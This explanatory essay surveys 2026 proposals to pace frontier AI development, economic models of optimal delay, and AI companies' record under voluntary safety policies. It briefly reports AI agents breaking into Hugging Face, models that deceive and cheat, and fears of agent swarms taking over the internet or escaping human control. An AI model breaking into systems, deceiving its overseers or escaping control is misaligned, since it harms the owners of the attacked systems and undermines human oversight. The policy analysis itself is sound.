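By September, Amodei had decided that testing finished models was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reached this view because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier company, setting common limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and trying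 to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei also tried to answer an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knows what to do with the extra time. He agreed that this was true in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and compared alignment work on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. This option-value argument depends on researchers learning quickly enough during the delay.

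In late November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the idea into five principles for legislation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before commercial release, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test and audit models, and the regulator could forbid the release of one that was too dangerous.
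- Embedded evaluators would check safety practices from inside the company.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would hold back the most capable models, either by capping the computing power spent on new capabilities or by forbidding companies to train and deploy models above a given level of ability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second version and would leave the levels to an agency.

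He would also let states set stricter rules, which the FRONTIER Act would largely prevent.

OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving past each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

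OpenAI proposes using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, about as unsure of the next fragment of text as someone choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Companies cut text into fragments of different sizes and test on different documents, so two equally good models can get different scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate the measure differently, according to UA.News. Perplexity could also miss much of the progress that comes from reinforcement learning, since that method doesn't train models to predict text. OpenAI's plan doesn't explain what government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

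| Proposal | Who is covered | Stages with a gate | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Models planned above 10²⁶ operations | Planning, training, end of training, release | The company; the agency repeats a sample | The agency and its board | None described |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Release, on condition of taking part | Energy Department, with outside assessors | Nobody on the strength of test results | No clause |
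| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | None; emergency orders reach development, release and internal use | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Administrative hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
| ControlAI | Models above 10²⁵ operations, data centres, applications | Training, operation of data centres, applications | The commission | Its security board | None described |
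| Amodei, June | Models above a computing threshold | Release | An agency or authorised private bodies | The government, over four risks | None named |
| Amodei, November | Leading developers | Training, internal use, release, and use in building successors | Agencies or licensed bodies, plus embedded evaluators | The regulator | None named |
| OpenAI | All frontier developers | Each new level of capability | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

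Even without an appeals clause, a company could generally challenge a federal agency's final decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, though a case can last longer than a model's commercial life.

### What a waiting period would cost

Amodei's plan would limit pace by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors, with narrow exceptions for safety work. The relevant agency could extend the wait substantially, for example from 75 days to a year. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Anthropic* (2026), quotes him as hoping that the wait would also keep people active in AI development and allow longer safety tests.

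The cost depends on whether the wait adds to the time between generations. Suppose generations come six months apart and a 75-day wait, about two and a half months, adds fully to each one. The interval becomes 8.5 months. The share of generations lost is

added delay ÷ (normal interval + added delay) = 2.5 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 29 percent

Over five years, about seven generations would arrive instead of ten. A 60-day wait would reduce the number of generations by about 25 percent, and a 90-day wait would reduce it by about 33 percent.

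The loss can also be close to zero. After finishing a model, a company may spend months running safety tests, preparing data and installing chips for the next run, and it can use its older models for all of this work. If the work takes 75 days anyway, the wait does not delay the next model. If only 50 of the 75 days overlap with other work, the wait adds 25 days and reduces the number of generations by about 12 percent.

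The rule would matter more if AI research sped up. If automated research cut the interval between generations to two months, a full 75-day wait would more than double that interval and reduce the number of generations by about 56 percent. If each model is needed to build the next, the wait would limit the industry to slightly fewer than five generations a year, however fast the research went. A fixed wait might therefore barely slow the industry at its ordinary pace and still prevent the runaway case that worries Amodei most.

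A company could get round a required wait between generations of models by releasing many small improvements, none large enough to count as a new generation. It could also spend the wait buying chips and then make each generation a bigger step. The agency would need authority to define a new generation as well as to set the length of the wait.

### Licensed private regulators

Government agencies write rules slowly and struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a way round both problems in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A public body would license private organisations that write safety standards and certify developers who meet them. Joining would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models,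 unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. The public body could revoke the licence of a private regulator that ignored violations.

Ball claims that private bodies can hire experts and revise technical standards much faster than an agency can, while competition between them discourages pointless requirements. Fathom makes a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't fix a single testing method in law. Unlike Ball's plan, the act would require the largest developers to hire a verifier. In July the White House was considering a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for American brokerages, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

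The claim about speed is plausible for changes to tests, but officials would still need time to set up the system. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. Companies might also favour lenient regulators, which the Act addresses by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if the models it assessed proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act.

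That penalty may come too late, because catastrophes are rare. If a careful verifier kept the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1 percent and a careless one let it rise to 1 percent, the careless one would still have a 95 percent chance of a clean record after five years. Officials would have to judge verifiers by their near misses and methods, which would require much of the expertise that officials were not supposed to need under private regulation.

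American constitutional law also limits how much power a private body can hold. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington blocked FINRA, a private regulator, from expelling a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, could review the decision. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem because a verifier can only refer a dangerous model to the Commerce Secretary, who decides whether to stop it.

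### Free speech and the power to license

The First Amendment could be a larger obstacle to licensing in the United States. If publishing a model counts as speech, requiring permission first is a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens, and courts strike down most of those.

The closest precedents concern software. In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, to get an export licence before he could publish an encryption program. In 1999 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no assurance of prompt review by a judge. The opinion isn't binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules.

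Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A third, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that broke DVD copy protection. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

A government defending an AI licence would rely on *Corley*. It would argue that a model that can break into computers is dangerous because of what it does, and that courts allow reasonable limits on conduct even when these burden some speech. A developer would reply that a language model mostly produces text, and that a regulator who refuses a licence because of what the text might contain is censoring it. Trained parameters are harder to defend as speech than source code, since people can read source code but nobody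 reads billions of numbers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to accept at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. No appeals court has settled the question.

A limit on training is probably easier to defend legally than a ban on publishing a model's parameters, because a company running calculations in its own data centre isn't communicating with anyone. Rules limited to Amodei's four risks would be legally safer than the broader requirements in *Certified Safe*, which could cover bias and misinformation and so lead to accusations that officials are judging opinions.

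In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court required a licensing body to decide quickly, to go to court itself if it wanted to forbid a film, and to carry the burden of proof there. The FRONTIER Act fits this pattern fairly well because its orders are short and the Secretary bears the burden of proof, though a company would have to ask for its own hearing. ControlAI's commission would be more open to legal challenge, because it could forbid a system from reaching outside networks, even with authorisation, whenever it judged the arrangement unsafe by design. Discretion that broad troubled the judges in Bernstein's case.

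*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over the June restrictions on Anthropic. The suit might have produced a ruling, but the Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions completely at the end of that month, which removed most of the reason for a court to decide.

### Critics who want a ban

Some critics think these proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, answered Amodei's November essay by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", UA.News reports.

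The length of the waiting period gives these critics some support. If a dangerous model is four generations away, it would arrive in 24 months at the six-month pace, and in 34 months with a full 75-day wait for each generation. That ten-month delay is a little less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, and it would be shorter if the waits overlapped with other work. An agency could extend the wait, but someone would have to persuade it to while rivals complained about the delay.

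One difficulty with a ban is defining what it covers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Developers can confirm most of these traits only after training a model. A ban would therefore also need a restriction before training, perhaps a cap on computing power, which officials would have to set low enough to leave a margin for error. A low cap would also block some harmless, useful models.

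Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the benefits are large. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI similarly would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. Casar would put the prohibition into law now, while both companies would keep building until evidence showed they should stop. Under Amodei's plan, a regulator would help make that judgment, but OpenAI has not explained who would make it.

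## Economic models of how fast to move when the danger is unknown

Amodei's case for pacing depends on people learning something useful during the delay. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the trade-off between acting now and waiting to learn more, first for building on wild land and recently for AI. They agree that uncertainty can justify waiting, but the best delay in their models ranges from zero to more than fifty years, depending mostly on how people are assumed to learn about the danger.

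### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a natural area if nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. Building destroys the wilderness for good, while waiting keeps both choices open. Someone who builds now gives up the chance to act on what people learn later, and Arrow and Fisher counted that lost chance as a cost of building. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year, and it holds even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

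Suppose a new technology is worth +100 to society if it is safe and −1,000 if it is disastrous, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. Never launching it is worth zero. Launching it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

Society could wait for a test instead. If waiting costs a tenth of the benefit, a safe technology is worth 90 by the time the results arrive. The value of waiting then depends on the test:

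- A perfect test: 0.9 × 90 = 81
- A test that catches half the disasters: 0.9 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 31
- A test that teaches nothing, followed by a launch anyway: 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −19

Launching after a test is better than giving up the technology only if the test catches at least 19 percent of disasters. These figures also assume that the test never rejects a safe technology. If the test that catches half the disasters also rejected a fifth of the safe technologies, its value would fall from 31 to about 15.

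If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, launching now is worth 89 and waiting for the perfect test is worth 89.1. A test that missed one disaster in a hundred would eliminate that advantage. Not knowing the danger is therefore a weak reason to wait on its own. Waiting makes sense if the danger is fairly likely or very large and the delay produces a decent test. Whether delay would produce one for AI is an open empirical question.

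The example also assumes that society can't undo a launch. If it could withdraw the technology after losing only 50, launching now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, more than the 81 from a perfect test. Testing before release is therefore worth more for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, than for models that run only on their developers' servers.

### When time alone reveals the danger

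Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. People may discover seriously harmful uses for the new technology, such as disinformation that damages democracy or AI-aided cyberattacks, which would count as a disaster in the model. If that happens, a sector that has already switched may be unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

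In the model, nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, and each year without one makes it less likely that one is. The numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and assumes that, if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under the model's updating rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. A planner who cares about everyone lets the sectors with the smallest potential damage switch to the new technology first and the most dangerous ones last.

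Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption takes longer in the fast case partly because a fast-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and partly because missing a few early years matters less when output will grow quickly for a very long time. But adoption starts sooner in the fast case. The model's formula has the first sector switching after about 9 years, compared with about 18 in the slow case. The first switch is delayed in both cases partly because the two technologies begin equally good, so there is little to gain from switching early.

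The result reverses in sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the new technology's output, so faster growth there leads to faster adoption.

Private companies switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing each sector by the expected harm to everyone else, or banning use in the most dangerous sectors until enough years have passed without a disaster. A uniform tax can fail because it doesn't change the order in which sectors switch. A social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, and it would be among the first to switch despite the tax.

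The figures of 40 and 60 years describe how quickly ordinary industries should adopt a technology, so they don't apply directly to training a frontier model, which could be dangerous inside the laboratory before any industry uses it. They also depend heavily on how soon a disaster would occur. If one took two years on average to arrive instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 years in the slower-growth case.

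The most important assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that learning happens at a fixed rate, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before the technology is widely adopted, but they also list learning through use among their model's omissions.

### When only use reveals the danger

Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) changed that assumption and reached nearly the opposite advice. In the first of the model's two periods, society chooses what share of the economy adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals that share, so society learns nothing without adoption.

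Suppose there are two periods that count equally. Full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 100 per period, but if AI is harmful, it also does damage of 1,000 per period. With a 15 percent chance of harm, full adoption in the first period is worth 100 − 150 = −50 on average. But society also learns whether AI is harmful. There is an 85 percent chance that it isn't, in which case the second period is worth 100. The two periods together are worth −50 + 85 = 35 on average, so society should accept the expected early loss, provided it can drop the technology if it proves harmful. With these numbers, this holds as long as the chance of harm is below about 18 percent.

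If society can't reverse adoption and can't learn from use, it does best to adopt fully when the chance of harm is below 10 percent and not at all when it is above. If it can learn from use, the best first-period adoption is about 56 percent of the economy at a 9 percent chance of harm and about 45 percent at 11 percent. An optimist should therefore adopt more slowly, to protect some sectors from harm, while a moderate pessimist should adopt faster, because limited use is the only way to learn whether the technology is harmful. A thorough pessimist should still not adopt at all.

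Gans is probably right about many of the harms he has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. Laboratory tests cannot show how chatbots will change schools once every pupil and teacher has adapted to them. His argument is much weaker for a model that might escape human control, because the first clear sign of the danger could be the catastrophe itself. Gans accepts that testing without adoption, which he calls "lab learning", suits products such as medicines and building materials.

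The two papers therefore support different rules for different harms. A regulator might require tests before release to check whether a model can help make biological weapons, where one mistake could be disastrous, but monitor its effects on classrooms or jobs as it spreads. Releasing a model to a small group of users first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is a compromise that allows some learning through use while limiting the risk.

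### When the company knows more than the regulator

The planners in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's model have all the information there is, but a real regulator usually knows less than the company about the company's own models. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the rule that does best in the worst case when the regulator does not know what the company may learn or how soon.

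The proposed policy is a sandbox that a company pays a fixed fee to enter. The company can then do as much research as it likes, with no further tax, until it reaches a set level of development, where it must stop.

The reason is that a company's interests differ from society's. In the worked case, suppose the company would receive the whole benefit of 100 but pay only 200 of the 1,000 in damage. It would want to continue as long as the chance of disaster was below one in three, while society would want to stop above about 9 percent. If the company is pessimistic enough to stop by itself, society would want it to stop too, and the regulator doesn't need to interfere. The problem arises when the company becomes slightly more optimistic. A few quiet months might lower its estimate from 30 percent to 20 percent, and it would continue when society would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call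 this weak optimism, and it fits catastrophes well because they cause no harm until they happen.

A hard limit on research protects against optimism based on weak evidence, but a tax on each extra unit of research may not. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under some such taxes the worst-case loss is unbounded. The regulator can move the limit as it learns more, but it should respond only to changes in its own view of the danger. A commission that raised the limit whenever the company sounded confident would lose this protection. This is an economic argument for giving a regulator its own experts.

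*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both through time and through use. The best rule in that model is a cap on how far the technology may have advanced by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A company can always go slower than the cap, and society doesn't lose if it does so to wait for news. The cap is also the only rule with this worst-case guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later, which matters for a commission whose members change every few years.

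Amodei's waiting period, which an agency could lengthen, resembles this adjustable cap more than a permanent ban or a fixed tax does. But the theorem describes only the form of the rule. The regulator has to set the cap using its own estimate of the danger, and a sufficiently worried regulator would set it at zero. The regulator also has to measure how advanced a model is, and neither computing power nor perplexity is a very good measure.

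### What the extra time has to produce

Delay can reveal danger, and it can also reduce it if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this second effect in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan tests whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a limit on how far the country falls behind schedule.

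His numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which has proposed capping each company's existential risk at, for example, 1 percent a month. In the scenario, a leading company goes in 18 months from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, the chance of losing control along the way is 75 percent. The last model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times to meet the cap.

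If the company put every chip into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and all of them together about 17. Suppose the country can tolerate a 12-month delay, which gives it 30 months in total. If safety research were only 57 percent as productive as assumed, the halvings would take all 30 months, leaving no computing power for development. Below that productivity, the regulator can't keep both promises, whatever rules it writes.

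A feasible plan needs research that is up to about a fifth more productive than that minimum. The company first spends a period on safety research alone, then develops its models at the original speed. Because computing power in the scenario quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can match the original pace of research with one-eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

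Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so these figures only show how large that reduction would have to be for a slower pace to be worthwhile. In the model, each step to a more powerful AI carries some danger at any speed, but a dangerous AI also adds risk every month it is in use. A slower schedule lengthens that exposure, and safety research must at least make up for the added risk.

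A company can also do more safety research without slowing capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) compares taking chips for this work from capability research with taking them from paying customers. In its model, taking them from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent and leaves every development date unchanged. Customers lose roughly two months' worth of service, spread over the 18 months. A 51 percent chance of losing control would still alarm most regulators, but the comparison shows that a rule on how companies use their computing power could reduce the risk even if rivals made a slowdown impossible.

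### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, leaves out learning and considers how much danger would be worth accepting if everyone knew its size. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained.

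In these models, the best pace depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma), that also measures dislike of risk. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never rise above a ceiling.

Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 they consume in a year, and this multiple rises as people get richer. In the model, society should use AI until the multiple equals the yearly growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that ratio is 10. The time it takes the multiple to reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, it takes 40 years, consumption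 rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises 57 percent, and the total chance of extinction is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the ratio is only 5, which is already below today's multiple of six, so society should never start using AI, whichever value of γ is right.

Jones then replaced the yearly risk with a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at the start or brings permanent benefits. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. He also tried an extreme case in which AI makes people infinitely rich immediately, and another in which it cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

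| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, which many economists find more realistic, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify much more, because extra years don't lose value as people get richer. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year plus the yearly chance of dying, so halving the death rate cuts the total discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. This makes a life worth a third more, which is enough by itself to offset about a 25 percent chance of extinction.

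Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether people also live longer. With a lower discount rate and no medical gains, it drops to 3.1 percent in the infinite-wealth case for γ of 2. With longer lives it rises to 91 percent, because so many future people would enjoy them. Readers who find that absurd have some reason to doubt how the model adds up lives. It treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people, and Jones notes that many would consider extinction worse.

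The model also leaves out any chance to make AI safer by waiting. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added pauses. Houlden reported in August 2025 that a coding error had affected the results, and that the corrected version favours a pause in some cases where the original did not.

### People who lose by delay

The strongest recent argument against a long delay comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought fears about AI to a wide audience. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligent AI could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

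In his simplest example, the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence and the medicine it would bring, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* can be as high as 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

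Few people would swap 40 fairly certain years of life for a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years and a 97 percent chance of immediate death, even though the gamble gives slightly more years on average. Bostrom's later models give less weight to each additional year of life, and some let the risk fall over time. In those models, a delay is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years.

A rough version of his calculation shows why. A life expectancy of 40 years means that about 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth every year. In the first year the risk falls to 45 percent, so the chance of success rises by a tenth, from 50 to 55 percent, which easily outweighs the deaths. After about nine years the risk is down to about 19 percent, and waiting another year no longer does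 more good than harm. If safety work halved the risk every year, the best delay would be only about four years. If it cut the risk by 1 percent a year, even the first year of waiting would do more harm than good.

Bostrom would move quickly until AI matches human abilities and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers could then study the dangerous system itself. But people would have to stop at exactly that point despite great pressure to continue, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In Li Gan's model, pausing late has another problem because the company may already have passed the risk ceiling.

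This argument depends on counting only people now alive. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer wait for a small reduction in the chance of extinction, because a few decades matter little compared with all the lives that might follow. Bostrom originally meant to analyse that view too, but he said when introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this might never get done. He also advised readers not to fixate on his numbers.

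Many living people also want things besides a long life, such as the survival of their children or their country. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so he would presumably benefit from faster medical progress. But in *full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

### Precaution on both sides

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until somebody proves it safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who later reviewed regulations for the Obama White House, argued that this version forbids every option, including regulation, because most decisions carry risks on every side. Refusing a nuclear power station may mean burning more coal, and delaying a drug leaves patients untreated. In his view, people who look to the principle for guidance have usually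 noticed only some of the risks. For AI, the neglected risks of delay might include diseases that go uncured and a rival country that doesn't slow down.

A common reply is that some harms can't be compensated afterwards. Society can normally let a company take risks because the company will have to pay for the damage. But a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of harm can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has no financial reason to consider the other $9 trillion. If the harm is extinction, nobody is left to pay or be paid. Fines and lawsuits therefore can't adequately deter companies from risking a catastrophe, and society has to rely more on prevention.

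This reply affects the worked case only through the size of the loss. If the disaster costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, launching now at a 1 percent risk is worth 99 − 100 = −1, down from 89. A test then needs to catch only about 11 percent of disasters to justify the wait, down from 99 percent. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, especially when nobody can assign probabilities to them.

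Harm that can't be compensated is a good reason to spend more on prevention and to set a lower threshold for action, but it doesn't by itself show that delay is the safer choice. Some writers go further and call extinction an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have happened, so delay could risk an infinite loss too. They also say that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries if democracies stopped.

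### Preparing without slowing down

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI would avoid strict rules for now but quickly build up the government's ability to regulate. They reason that AI could transform society within ten years, though nobody knows how, and that its military uses mean it will need some government oversight. They add that a competent regulator takes years to build, so a government that waits for proof of danger will have to improvise.

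Most of their proposals would cost companies little. Developers would report test results and security measures to the government in confidence and publish the less sensitive information. Auditors would later check whether developers had followed their own plans. Employees who warn officials about a serious danger would have legal protection even if nobody had broken a law. An agency would define which models count as frontier models, because a threshold written into a statute can quickly become useless. California's S.B. 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

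Winter and Bullock propose that governments spend almost without limit on preparation, even on measures with a 95 percent chance of being wasted, because the stakes are so high. They oppose rules that slow innovation because they think innovation usually benefits society in the long run and governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their example is a 1992 American law on home audio taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

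In the worked case, this means paying for a better test while launches continue. That makes sense if today's models resemble the 1 percent case and only later ones the 10 percent case, because the test will be ready when it is needed. But preparing a test does not prevent an irreversible launch with a 10 percent chance of disaster from happening first. Winter and Bullock agree that serious signs of danger could make binding rules necessary. They wrote in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei regards that kind of event as reason enough to limit the pace.

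Even their approach needs someone with legal power to act on what the government learns. An agency could learn from reports and audits that a model was dangerous, but without something like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, it would be no better able to stop the model. Congress could grant that power now without contradicting their argument, since the agency might never use it.

### Where the numbers come from

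None of these models is evidence about how dangerous AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling the median answer to a survey of AI experts, and Jones describes his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up". Li Gan's 75 percent comes from an example the AI Futures Project worked out for its own proposal. Changing such a number can reverse a model's advice, as going from 1 to 10 percent does in the worked case, and informed people disagree by far more than that. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a forecasting study in which the 75th-percentile estimate for extreme AI risks was about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate.

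The models are more useful for finding out why people disagree. Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans about whether a technology's dangers can be discovered without widespread use, and researchers can investigate that question for one kind of harm at a time. Bostrom's optimal delay and Li Gan's test of whether pacing can succeed both depend on how fast safety work reduces the risk, and a commission could collect evidence on that rate. Whether to count people who haven't been born is a moral question, and the answer can change the best delay from a few years to many decades even when people agree on the facts.

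## How AI companies have behaved under voluntary rules

Much of the case for a commission depends on how AI companies behave when nobody can order them to stop. About three years of evidence bear on this, all of it observational. No country has put frontier developers under a licensing body, so there is no regulated group to compare them with. The companies also faced some government pressure. California's disclosure law has applied since January 2026, European officials gained enforcement powers in August, and executives knew throughout that Congress might do more.

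### Promises the companies wrote for themselves

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks within a year. The frameworks consist of if-then promises. For example, if a model could give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted to build a biological weapon, Anthropic would not release it without stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic also promised to stop training more powerful models until the safeguards for them were ready.

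The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the biological-weapons threshold, so it released the model with the stronger protections. But about a week earlier it had narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally. Its revised policy separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, which outside evaluators have since criticised. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. The company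 also said its tests often gave ambiguous results and governments had been slower to act than it had hoped.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that within two years all three leading developers "walked back or worked around" their safety promises. The paper lists no cases, but they are easy to find, and Anthropic's February revision is the clearest. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax the requirements in its safety framework if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The head of the team responsible for the framework had left that post a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI had reassigned his predecessor in July 2024, according to Obsolete's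 *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

The evidence against Google is weaker. Since February 2025, it has made some of its safeguards conditional on other developers adopting similar ones. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro but published the safety report only weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. Publishing a report late is less serious than dropping a promise, so the group's claim is fair for all three companies only if "worked around" includes cases this mild.

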